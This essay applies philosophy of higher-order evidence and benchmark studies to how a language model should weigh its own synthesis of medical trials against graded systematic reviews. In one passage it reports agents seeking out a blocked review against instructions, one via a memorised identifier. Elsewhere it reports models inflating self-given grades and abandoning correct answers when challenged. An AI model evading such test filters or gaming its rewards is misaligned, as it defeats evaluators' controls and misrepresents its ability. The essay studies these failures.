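A model's accuracy at finding a review's main conclusion could be as low as 70%, because it can misread a review in ways that look like competent reading. It might take "low certainty" to mean that the effect is small, or "we are uncertain whether it works" to mean that it doesn't. It might report the result for one age group as the result for everyone. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, models often stated findings too broadly, but the tests didn't measure how often a model gets a review's conclusion backwards, so the 95% used here is an assumption.

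The model may also misread verdicts in favour of its own answer. Suppose it still misreads 5% of verdicts, but always by mistaking a verdict that contradicts its answer for one that supports it. Agreement should then make it 88% confident instead of 91%, because some of the verdicts it reads as agreeing actually disagree.

If the errors are independent, the model has more reason to reread the review when it seems to disagree with it than when it seems to agree. With 95% reading accuracy, the model has misread the verdict in about 9% of apparent disagreements and about 3% of apparent agreements. Unlike weighing the trials again, rereading doesn't require the skill that the warnings put in doubt. The model can find the sentence stating the conclusion, check which outcome and which people it covers, and compare it with the review's summary table.

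### When the verdict seems absurd

Philosophers often discuss preemption with the example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey argues that a patient who has set aside all her own reasons can't reject this advice. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks the patient would then be relying again on her own undercut reasons. If a trustworthy colleague has told you that a red lamp is shining on some objects, seeing red when you look again doesn't show that the colleague was wrong. He argues that a patient's own medical opinions likewise can't show that the doctor has made a mistake.

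Grundmann thinks the patient can still use reasons from outside medicine. If doctors prescribed pills in such numbers, the patient would probably have heard about it, so she can infer that other doctors would disagree with this one. People can also reject an expert's claim if it contradicts itself or conflicts with what experts in another field know. But Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no information about other doctors, could rationally believe the advice.

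On Bokros's view, she can compare two probabilities. She may be 99% sure that the doctor knows better than she does, but 99.9999% sure that she shouldn't take so many pills. She should then give up the less certain belief, that the doctor knows better on this question. That seems right in this case, since it is hard to believe that she should trust the doctor over everything she knows about pills just because she can't ask another doctor.

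Grundmann is right, though, that when an expert's claim seems absurd, that is poor evidence against it. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, which has no car behind it, and offers a switch to the third. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in studies about 85% of people stay with their first choice, usually because they think the two unopened doors are equally likely to hide the car.

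A model that finds "little or no effect" hard to believe after reading six positive trials is in a much less extreme position than the patient. Its surprise comes mainly from trials it may have weighed badly, so it shouldn't overrule the reviewers on that basis. It can still use the kinds of evidence Grundmann allows, such as whether other panels reached the same conclusion or whether the review contradicts itself, for instance by reporting no effect in the text and a large one in the table. Grundmann's argument also doesn't rule out that the model has misread the verdict, and it should consider that possibility, just as a patient who thinks her doctor said "4,000 pills" has probably misheard.

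### When the model has a trial that the reviewers lacked

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves trust because she has more information, and an analyst expert because she is better at judging what the information shows. Many experts are both, but someone can be one without being the other. A panel that finished its search two years ago may weigh trials much better than a model that has access to newer ones. The model should then try to combine the newer trials with the panel's better judgment.

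Bokros illustrates the problem with an amateur detective. A chief inspector announces that suspect A probably committed a murder. The amateur, who hasn't seen the police files, finds evidence the police don't have that seems to point to suspect B. He shouldn't ignore it just because the inspector knows more about the case. Adam Elga's rule for such cases is to treat the adviser as a guru, which means believing what she would believe if she also had the new evidence. But the amateur may not know what the inspector would conclude from it. Evidence that seems to implicate B might fit A better when compared with the files.

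Suppose the model finds a large trial, published after the review, that reports a benefit from the supplement. The model should start from the review and then take the trial into account. If it started from its own "yes" and the trial had contributed to that answer, it would count the trial twice.

With the original figures, if the model reads the review's answer as "no", the supplement has an 18.5% chance of working, or odds of about 0.23. Suppose a trial this large comes out positive 80% of the time if the supplement works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A single positive trial then multiplies the odds by 8, to about 1.8, which reverses the review's answer and should leave the model 64% confident that the supplement works.

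But this assumes that the model has judged the trial correctly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model would read the trial as positive whatever the truth, because it misreads the result or overlooks a serious flaw. The probability that it reads the trial as positive is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 if the supplement works, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it doesn't. A positive reading therefore only triples the odds that the supplement works, to about 0.68, or a probability of 41%. The model should be much less sure of the reviewers' "no" than before, but should still favour it.

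The evidence of models' errors that gave the model a reason to consult the review therefore also limits how far a new trial should move it away from the review. The model can reduce this problem by using the reviewers' methods. If they marked down earlier trials because many participants dropped out, it can check how many dropped out of the new one. It can also check whether the review already included the trial, preferably by looking at the list of included studies. Failing that, the date when the reviewers stopped searching is a better guide than the review's publication date.

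The model also needs to look for other recent trials. If its search favours positive results, it may have found the one later trial that reported a benefit and missed two that didn't.

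## Are graded reviews more reliable than syntheses by language models?

Adopting the reviewers' verdict on the supplement makes sense only if reviewers are right more often than models. Most researchers who compare the two treat a published review as the right answer and count how often a model reaches the same conclusion. This method can't show whether the review was right or whether the model was more accurate, because it counts every disagreement as the model's error.

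Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the reviews are right 85 times, and a model gives the same answer as the reviews 80 times. With that level of agreement, the model could be right as few as 65 times, if it repeats all 15 of the reviews' mistakes, or as many as 95 times, if those mistakes are all among the 20 disagreements.

### Giving models the reviewers' studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Annotators turned 284 of the reviews' findings into questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each finding. A model could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and its answer counted as correct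 if it matched the reviewers' conclusion.

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Performance was worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, because the models tended to choose a more definite answer. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

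DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study, taken alone, pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. The models may instead have been bad at combining results. Several trials that are each too small to show an effect can show one when combined, so a review can properly reach an answer that no single study supports. DeepSeek V3 also judged what each individual study showed, so the 41% may partly reflect its misreadings.

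The models also had less information than the reviewers. They got the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest. The answer key isn't always fair to them either, because annotators recorded "no difference" even when reviewers had written "no significant difference", which may only mean that the trials were too small to detect one. A model that answered "uncertain effect" would then be marked wrong, even though that might be the better description. *Beyond Statistical Significance*, a study of Cochrane reviews from 2017 to 2022, found that reviewers rarely interpreted such results with nuance.

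Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, ran a similar test with 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically. Three models scored each model-written conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. Gemini Flash 2.5 had the best average, 3.17. Its average was almost the same whether it received the right abstracts or had to pick them out of 25,000, so its main difficulty was drawing the conclusion.

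When the researchers reversed the claims in the abstracts, every model's score fell to about 1 because the models wrote up the reversed findings. Ha and colleagues treat this as a failure to reject false evidence. But agreement among a dozen abstracts is some reason to accept their claims, so the result is better evidence of how much a synthesis depends on its sources.

### Letting agents find the studies

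In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems with web search the questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews and asked for a one-paragraph conclusion to each. In one version of the test, a filter blocked the review itself, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review.

The researchers split each conclusion into single facts and had a model compare them with the review, after checking that the model's judgments matched doctors' judgments. A system's precision is the share of its facts that the review supports, with a deduction for contradictions. Its recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the system includes. The F1 score combines the two, with a maximum of 1.

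| System | F1 with the review blocked | F1 with the review available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.220 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.194 | 0.213 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, reached 0.411 with the review blocked. A true statement lowers the score if the review doesn't support it, so these scores don't mean that most of what the systems wrote was false. It is more worrying that between 45% and 84% of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

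The researchers read 20 of the agents' logs and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or giving an effect size that appeared in no source. They found search errors in only six, but the true number may be higher because missing trials are hard to detect from a log.

The review's own conclusion scored 0.95, but no second team of human reviewers took the test. Another team might have emphasised different facts and scored well below that, so the gap between 0.411 and 0.95 probably overstates the reviewers' advantage.

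A model that defers to a review has to report it correctly. Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer tools with the review available. At least one fact contradicted the review in 51% of the conclusions from OpenEvidence (a tool for clinicians), 56% of those from Google's AI Overview and 59% of those from its AI Mode. Some of the tools may never have opened the review, and an answer can get a detail wrong but the main verdict right. Still, contradictions this common are a good reason for a model to reread any review it defers to.

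Two results can also be described as close when they support different conclusions. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, used an automated system to study whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages, including those written by people. The system estimated an advantage of 0.143 for the models, where 0 means no difference, while a published meta-analysis had found 0.020. The researchers call this close agreement because the gap is smaller than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work. But the system's uncertainty range, from 0.059 to 0.226, excludes zero, so someone who read only its report would conclude that models are more persuasive, whereas the published estimate is close to no difference.

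It isn't clear which estimate is better. The system left out two of the seven studies in the published analysis and included an irrelevant one, but it found a study that came out after the human reviewers finished searching.

Judging answers without comparing them to a published review avoids some of these problems. For *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts assessed answers to 100 medical questions. They rated 77 of the new system's answers as highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of three existing systems. Experts can give credit for an answer that improves on a published review, but they may not notice when an answer leaves out a trial they don't know about.

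### Where models did better than people

otto-SR follows the steps of a systematic review instead of just answering a question. According to Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, it uses GPT-4.1 to decide which papers qualify and o3-mini-high to extract their data. In the tests that *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports, it competed with graduate-level researchers:

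| Task | What counted as right | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies | The original reviewers' decisions | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting ineligible studies | The original reviewers' decisions | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data accurately | The original reviewers' data after a blinded check | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The data extraction test is the fairest of these, because the blinded check could correct the original reviewers' mistakes.

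otto-SR then reproduced and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had 64. After two people had checked its output, two reviews had a statistically significant result that they had lacked before, and one lost a significant result. The human checkers' judgment served as the right answer here, so these changes are the work of people and models together. Some of the 50 extra studies may also be newer than the original searches, so the reviewers didn't necessarily miss them.

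This is good evidence that models can beat trained people at parts of a review. The tests covered screening, data extraction and judging the risk of bias in each study, but not the final judgment of what the evidence shows and how certain it is. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers hadn't released the system publicly as of 2026. A chatbot answering a question about the supplement hasn't followed otto-SR's procedure, so otto-SR's results don't show how accurate the chatbot is.

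Other studies suggest that models are better at screening papers than at later steps. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this on two questions about liver disease. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) found that models kept most relevant papers during screening but didn't extract all of the evidence. But even in screening, *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (Sung, Altahsh and Garrison, 2026) found that GPT-5 and a specialised tool ranked some studies in Cochrane reviews so low that people would still need to read every abstract.

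### How reviews go wrong

Reviews take 67 weeks on average, according to Polzak and colleagues, so new trials may appear before a review is published. Jung and colleagues report that Cochrane re-evaluates the literature every two years, and they cite a study by French and colleagues that found most conclusions remain stable. otto-SR's update changed statistical significance in 3 of 12 reviews, but with so few reviews the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 57%. A result can also gain or lose significance when the numbers change very slightly.

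A review may also rely on trials that journals later retract. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 reviews that had pooled data from them. When they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials, the effect changed direction in 8.4% and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. These percentages apply only to analyses that contained a retracted trial, so the rates for all reviews are much lower. Smaller analyses were more vulnerable, and the odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high for an analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more.

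Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication, so reviewers often couldn't have known about them. But *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. A model can do better by looking up the retraction status of every trial a review includes. It shouldn't rely on memory, because models recognised few retracted papers in Thelwall's test.

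Reviewers also copy data incorrectly. The human researchers in otto-SR's test were 79.7% accurate. That rate would be alarming in published reviews, but careful teams may do better. Xu and colleagues accepted student volunteers only if they were at least 90% accurate in two rounds of training, and their two groups then agreed on 95.6% of the data. Their task was probably easier, because they took figures from finished meta-analyses instead of trial reports, and both groups could have made the same mistakes. Many data errors also wouldn't change a review's conclusion.

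Two competent panels can disagree even if neither makes a careless error. In otto-SR's screening test, the human researchers rejected about 18% of the studies that the original reviewers had included. Reviewers who use Cochrane's standard tool for judging bias in trials also agree only modestly. In Jung and colleagues' study, two doctors judged whether a Cochrane review supported or contradicted particular statements, and they gave the same answer 69% of the time. Disagreements like these could lead two panels to different verdicts, but we can't tell from them how often that happens, because panels can differ on several steps and still reach the same conclusion.

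### Whether a GRADE rating predicts what will last

*Virological outcomes of third-line antiretroviral therapy in a global context* reproduces a common wording of the GRADE levels, which defines them as predictions about further research. A high rating means that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence in the estimate. A low rating means that further research is very likely to change their confidence and will probably change the estimate itself.

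Researchers could test these forecasts by grouping old reviews by their ratings and counting how many estimates changed after new trials. If the ratings work, estimates with high certainty should change much less often than those with low certainty. The count should include only questions that have since been retested in a substantial trial, because an estimate nobody retests will look stable whether or not it is right.

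A useful rating has to separate the conclusions that last from the ones that don't, so the finding that most Cochrane conclusions remain stable isn't enough to show that the ratings are useful. MedEvidence can't test this either. Models matched the reviewers more often when certainty was high, but that might only mean that strong evidence is easier to interpret.

A model therefore shouldn't treat "moderate certainty" as an 85% chance of being right. The reasons for the rating are more useful. If reviewers marked the evidence down for imprecision, one large new trial might settle the question. If they marked it down because participants knew which treatment they were getting, another trial with the same flaw wouldn't help much.

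### When reviewers use AI too

Cochrane has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016 and is now investing in generative AI. It invited developers to submit AI tools for its reviewers to use. Slides from the National Academies show that Cochrane received 48 submissions and scored them on criteria such as data protection and responsible use of AI. The tools it scored included otto-SR and Elicit, the research assistant that found fewer than half of the eligible studies in Lau and Golder's test.

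If reviewers and a model use the same tool or similar ones, both may miss the same trials, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Their agreement would also be less reassuring if both tended to misread the same type of results table.

The model's answer can also depend on the review. Jung and colleagues found that agents looked for the Cochrane review even when told not to, and every system scored lower when the filter blocked it. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved a review from a database using an identifier it had memorised. When a model's answer matches the panel's, the model may have taken its answer from the panel, so it shouldn't count the match as independent confirmation.

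Under guidance from Cochrane and three partner organisations, the people who produce a review are ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*). This gives them a reason to catch a tool's mistakes, but the errors become more independent only if they check the tool's work against the papers.

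AI probably isn't yet shaping many of Cochrane's conclusions. In *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews*, published in Nature, Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes that current tools are far from ready for mainstream use and that reviews have so far taken longer with them than without. The editor also warns that nobody can examine most commercial tools to see whether they favour trials with good results for one drug company. Any such bias would affect every review made with the tool, so reviews that agree could share the same bias.

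### Which source does better on which questions

A recent graded review has the clearest advantage over a model's synthesis when studies conflict or are weak. In MedEvidence, models did worst on questions where the reviewers were uncertain or no single study pointed to the review's overall answer. The supplement question is such a case if the panel included the model's six positive trials and still found little or no effect. Reviewers can also read full papers that a model may be unable to open.

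A model may match a review when there are only a few studies, they all agree, and the model can read them in full. DeepSeek V3's 92% suggests that even an older model can usually reach the reviewers' answer in such cases. A model can also improve on a review when something has changed since the reviewers finished, such as a journal retracting one of the trials they included. That is a reason to correct the review on that point, but it doesn't show that the model would have weighed the other trials better.

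If no graded review exists, a model may not do as well as it does in these tests. MedEvidence used only reviews that had 12 or fewer references and whose studies all had at least an abstract in PubMed. Reviewers had already defined the questions and found the relevant studies. Where nobody has done that work, the evidence may be scattered across studies that measure different things, and a model will probably do worse.

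When two competent reviews conflict, knowing that reviews are generally reliable doesn't help a model choose between them. It can compare their search dates, the outcomes they measured and the studies they included. If one panel had a large trial that the other lacked, that may explain the conflict. But if both panels had the same trials and disagreed about how far to trust them, choosing between the reviews requires weighing flawed studies. Models have done worst at this task, so the model should give its own judgment little weight.

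## When should a warned model keep its own conclusion, and what should it report?

A model that abandons its conclusion after every credible warning will sometimes abandon one it reached by sound reasoning. It would do better to ignore only the mistaken warnings, but it may not be able to tell which ones those are. The model also has to decide what to tell the user. It can report a review's verdict or describe a disagreement even if it is unsure of the answer.

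### Why people can't ignore only the mistaken warnings

Lasonen-Aarnio's *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* describes Lobelia, who passes the time in a hut in the Pyrenees by working through the evidence from real crimes. She correctly concludes that Penelope committed one of them. A friend who specialises in expedition medicine then examines her and tells her that she has hypoxia, so her reasoning is probably faulty. The friend is mistaken, because people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia doesn't know this, but she keeps her belief anyway.

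Because Lasonen-Aarnio defends level-splitting, she can say that Lobelia still knows Penelope did it. She also thinks we are right to criticise Lobelia for showing a bad disposition, meaning a bad tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. Lasonen-Aarnio judges a disposition by how well it does in fairly normal cases of the same type, compared with other dispositions the person could have had. Lobelia tends to keep a belief even when an expert tells her that it came from faulty reasoning. Experts are usually right about this, so she would usually be keeping a belief she had reached badly.

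The ideal disposition would be to give up a belief only when the warning is right. Lasonen-Aarnio uses climbers to explain why people can't have it. Climbers check their harnesses and knots every time before relying on them. Checking only after a mistake would be more efficient, but a climber would have to respond to mistakes she hadn't noticed, and tiredness and altitude can impair the skills she would need. Lobelia would similarly have to distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that only seems good. Realistically, she can either keep her belief every time she gets such a warning or suspend judgment every time. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that suspending judgment is the better disposition, given plausible assumptions about how good true beliefs are and how bad false ones are.

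Those assumptions can change with the stakes. If a false belief would do serious harm, we can count it as worse, which strengthens the case for yielding. A model therefore has more reason to yield when a patient asks whether a supplement can replace her medication than when someone asks a trivia question.

This account lets a model keep a conclusion despite possible errors that would be very unusual. Someone who sees a tree outside her window couldn't tell it from a very realistic replica, but she can ignore that possibility because such replicas are so rare. A model can likewise ignore the possibility that someone forged all six supplement trials. But once it has good evidence that similar models often weigh trials badly, it can't ignore the possibility that it did too, because that mistake is now a normal one in its situation.

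Lasonen-Aarnio also distinguishes having a bad disposition from being blameworthy. If Lobelia's community had taught her that stubbornness was a virtue, she might be blameless, but her disposition would still be bad. We can therefore criticise a model's tendency to keep its conclusions despite warnings without deciding whether a model can be responsible for anything.

### The best plan to make

A developer who trains a model or writes its instructions has to choose a policy before any particular question comes up. In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, Schoenfield (2018) distinguishes between judging such a plan by what would happen if someone followed it perfectly and judging it by what would happen if she made it, even if she might not follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but usually runs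 late. Her best plan to make is to leave at 10, although leaving at 10:30 would be best if she followed her plans perfectly.

Schoenfield applies the distinction to Aisha, whose instruments support one answer to a degree of 0.99 but who has only an even chance of finding it at her altitude. If Aisha plans to be 99% confident in the answer that her instruments support, she will actually be 99% confident in whatever answer she reaches. These are the average Brier scores for that plan and two more cautious ones, where lower is better:

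| Aisha's planned confidence in the answer that her instruments support | Score if she follows the plan perfectly | Score to expect if she makes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 70% | 0.094 | 0.290 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The plan that would be most accurate if she could follow it is the least accurate one for her to make. Schoenfield proves that planning to have 50% confidence is best here on any "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score. On these measures, people always expect their own degree of confidence to score better than any other. If pilots were right 70% of the time, the best plan would be to have 70% confidence.

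Overconfidence can cancel the value of a model's work. If a model is right 70% of the time but reports 90% confidence in every answer, its average Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had reported 50% for every question. If it reported 70% instead, its score would improve to 0.21.

Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia doesn't prevent Aisha from lowering her confidence as planned. Developers can't always assume the same about a model, since the models Wang and colleagues tested made little use of their confidence even when told to. A developer who knows a model's track record may therefore get better results by correcting its stated probabilities after it answers than by telling it to be less confident.

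The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two objections that the philosopher Sophie Horowitz raises to Schoenfield's approach. If we judge plans by their consequences, the best plan for forming beliefs might include eating a sandwich before thinking. The best plan might also differ from one person to another, in which case the approach wouldn't show that everyone should heed warnings. These are reasonable objections to a general theory of rationality, but they matter less to a developer. A developer should be happy to include a comparable step, such as giving a model more computing time before it answers, and can test each model if the best policy differs between them.

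### Whether a model could do what people can't

People can't ignore only the mistaken warnings, but Agolli argues that an AI agent might be able to, at least sometimes. If a person misses an error when she assesses her reasoning, we naturally assume that nothing else in her is responding to that error. But in a model, the process that determines whether it keeps an answer might respond to information that the model can't use when it assesses the answer. The earlier experiments with probes found information about errors that was missing from models' self-grades, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

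Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that an agent reached and an evaluator warned about. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions came from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one and gets nothing for giving up either kind. The agent also has an internal signal, which is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones.

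| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never yield | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should always yield if it lacks the signal, as Lobelia should. When it has the signal, about 68% of the conclusions it keeps are sound, compared with 10% of all the conclusions the evaluator warned about.

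For this to work, the signal must be more than nine times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones, because unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones by nine to one. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as common. If it were instead present for 80% of the sound conclusions and 10% of the unsound ones, the agent would keep 80 sound and 90 unsound conclusions and score −10, which is worse than always yielding.

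That weaker signal has an AUROC of 0.85, the same as the probe that Orgad and colleagues tested on Mistral's trivia answers. A score that looks impressive in a test of self-assessment may not be enough to justify resisting a strong warning. A signal that varies in strength might still be useful at this AUROC if the agent kept only the conclusions with the strongest readings.

The result also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost three points instead of one, the agent would end up with 95 − 135 = −40 points even with Agolli's original signal, so it should always yield. Mistakes in medical advice could easily warrant a penalty this large.

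Most published error rates are much weaker warnings than the evaluator's. A model that gets 30% of such questions wrong can keep its "yes" with about 70% confidence without a special signal. The signal would matter if a warning were strong enough to show that the model's answer is probably wrong.

Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured whether a signal inside a model tracks sound reasoning. Existing experiments also don't show that an internal signal can guide which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while the model's self-assessment has no access to that signal. Agolli presents the example as a possibility, not as a description of any current model.

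Even a perfect signal of this kind wouldn't protect a model from a skewed search. Agolli uses "sound reasoning" to mean reasoning that responds competently to the available information, which may be misleading. His example assumes that the sound conclusions are true. If a model reasoned well from six positive trials but had missed the negative ones, the signal would still be present and would give the model a reason to keep a false "yes".

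Agolli suggests how researchers could look for a signal that a model's reasoning is sound. They would need cases where they knew the quality of the reasoning, including true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false ones reached by good reasoning. They would then give the model warnings, separately varying how accurate the warnings were, how reliable their source had been and how forceful they were. Most importantly, they would measure how much more often the signal appeared in sound reasoning than in unsound reasoning when the model's self-assessment had rejected the conclusion. They could also strengthen or weaken the signal directly and see whether this changed which conclusions the model kept.

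Until someone has run such tests on a model, it shouldn't assume it has a useful signal just because its "yes" seems well supported. A model that had overrated the trials might be just as confident in its answer, so for now an untested model should follow the same policy as Lobelia.

### When a good self-assessment overrules good conclusions

Agolli uses the same 1,000 cases to show how an agent could become worse if developers built it to give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, even if the self-assessment is usually right. He supposes that the self-assessment can't use the internal signal but has some other information, such as the result of an imperfect check of the reasoning. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

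| What the agent does | What its self-assessment does | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Gives it up | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Gives it up | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right 920 times in 1,000, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But the agent would give up 836 of those unsound conclusions anyway. Making the agent obey every rejection changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that it would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these cases, so obeying it would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

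This happens because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, which is usually when the reasoning was sound. The 101 cases where it disagrees with its self-assessment are therefore not a random sample, and they include most of the self-assessment's mistakes. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would see 92% and might reasonably conclude that the agent should obey.

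The numbers are invented, and other agents' self-assessments might be right more often in such cases. For example, when Gemma 3 27B reviewed its trivia answers, only about 16% of those it rejected were right, so withdrawing them would have been a good policy. This doesn't refute Agolli, because Gemma wasn't responding to an outside warning and the test measured correct answers rather than sound reasoning. But it shows that following self-criticism can work well, and that developers need to measure how often the self-criticism is right when following it would change the outcome.

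A disagreement between an agent and its self-assessment doesn't show which one is wrong. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment rightly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. A developer who records only whether the two agree can't distinguish this case from the 57 in which the agent is right.

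For the same reason, Agolli opposes training a model simply to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The model might learn to approve whatever it concludes instead of learning to reason better. He cites a 2025 study in which Africa and Ting rewarded models according to the grades they gave themselves, and the grades rose without a matching improvement in accuracy.

His alternative is to treat a negative self-assessment as a reason to check a conclusion, and to let it force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves results. Suppose the agent now has to decide which of its 140 retained conclusions to report, with the same points for sound and unsound ones. It can also check a conclusion first, which costs 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. The total scores are:

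| What the agent does with its 140 conclusions | Score |
|---|---|
| Reports only the 39 that the self-assessment approves | 37 |
| Reports all 140 without checking | 50 |
| Checks all 140 and reports the sound ones | 67 |
| Reports the approved 39 unchecked, checks the other 101 and reports the sound ones | 73.8 |

The self-assessment is a good reason to check the 101 conclusions but a poor reason to discard them, because 44 of them are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that passed. The advantage of checking depends on the check being reliable and taking little effort.

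### How models respond to being challenged

The evidence on real models is less encouraging than Agolli's example. He describes a 2025 study in which Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident Gemma 3 12B was in its answers and then gave it contrary advice. The model changed its answer very readily when its confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above that level. The researchers also found that models gave contrary advice more weight than the rules of probability justify, and became more confident in an earlier answer when they could see it.

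A model can be too easily swayed when it is unsure and too stubborn when it is confident. High confidence does not reliably indicate a sound conclusion, which limits the usefulness of the confidence threshold. For example, a model with six matching trials from a biased search might be confident enough to resist a correct warning.

Agolli also cites work from 2023 and 2024 by Laban and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Simply asking "Are you sure?" tells a model very little about whether it is wrong. Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer, and users challenge 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A challenge should lower its confidence to 54%:

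(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54

The model should therefore keep its answer, even though users challenge wrong answers twice as often as right ones. If they challenged both equally often, a challenge wouldn't be a reason to change its confidence. A user who names a trial the model missed gives it a much better reason to reconsider.

Agolli cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues' work for the claim that AI agents generally cannot correct their own errors without such feedback.

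That claim now looks too broad, since Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on trivia rose slightly after it reviewed its own answers. Asking a model to think again still does little to fix a doubtful synthesis, and it is better to have the model reread the papers or run a new search.

### What to report when the model and the review disagree

In the supplement example, the model's own "yes" disagrees with the review's verdict, so the earlier calculation leaves the model 65% confident in that verdict. Suppose a right verdict scores one point, a wrong one loses a point and no verdict scores nothing. The model might also be able to check the step that caused the disagreement, which would take 0.2 points off its score. Suppose the check reveals the right answer half the time, and the model otherwise reports the review's verdict.

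| What the model reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its own "yes" | −0.30 |
| No verdict | 0 |
| The review's verdict | +0.30 |
| The result of checking the disputed step, or the review's verdict if the check doesn't settle it | +0.45 |

When the model and the review agree, the model should be 91% confident. Reporting their shared answer immediately scores 0.82, while checking first scores 0.71. Checking is worthwhile when they disagree, as in Agolli's example.

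The model should first reread the review's conclusion, which it may have misread. Then it can look for its six trials in the review's lists of included and excluded studies. If the reviewers excluded one because it had no control group, the model can read that trial and check whether they were right.

Giving no verdict is easier to justify when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong verdict lost two points, the review's verdict would score 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 on average, slightly worse than saying nothing. But the model can also attribute the conclusion to the reviewers without endorsing it. The statement "a panel of reviewers found, with moderate certainty, that the supplement has little or no effect" is true as long as the model has read the review correctly, even if the panel was wrong.

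Withholding that statement would rarely help the user. She may have her own reasons to trust or distrust the panel, and she can look up the review. If no graded review exists and the model has strong reason to distrust its own weighing of the trials, giving no verdict makes more sense. The model can still describe the trials and explain why it hasn't drawn a conclusion.

The model should also mention the six positive trials when it reports the review's conclusion. The warnings are about the model's reasoning, so they give a doctor reading its answer no reason to ignore the trials. If the model leaves the trials out because it might misinterpret them, a doctor who could interpret them won't see them in the answer.

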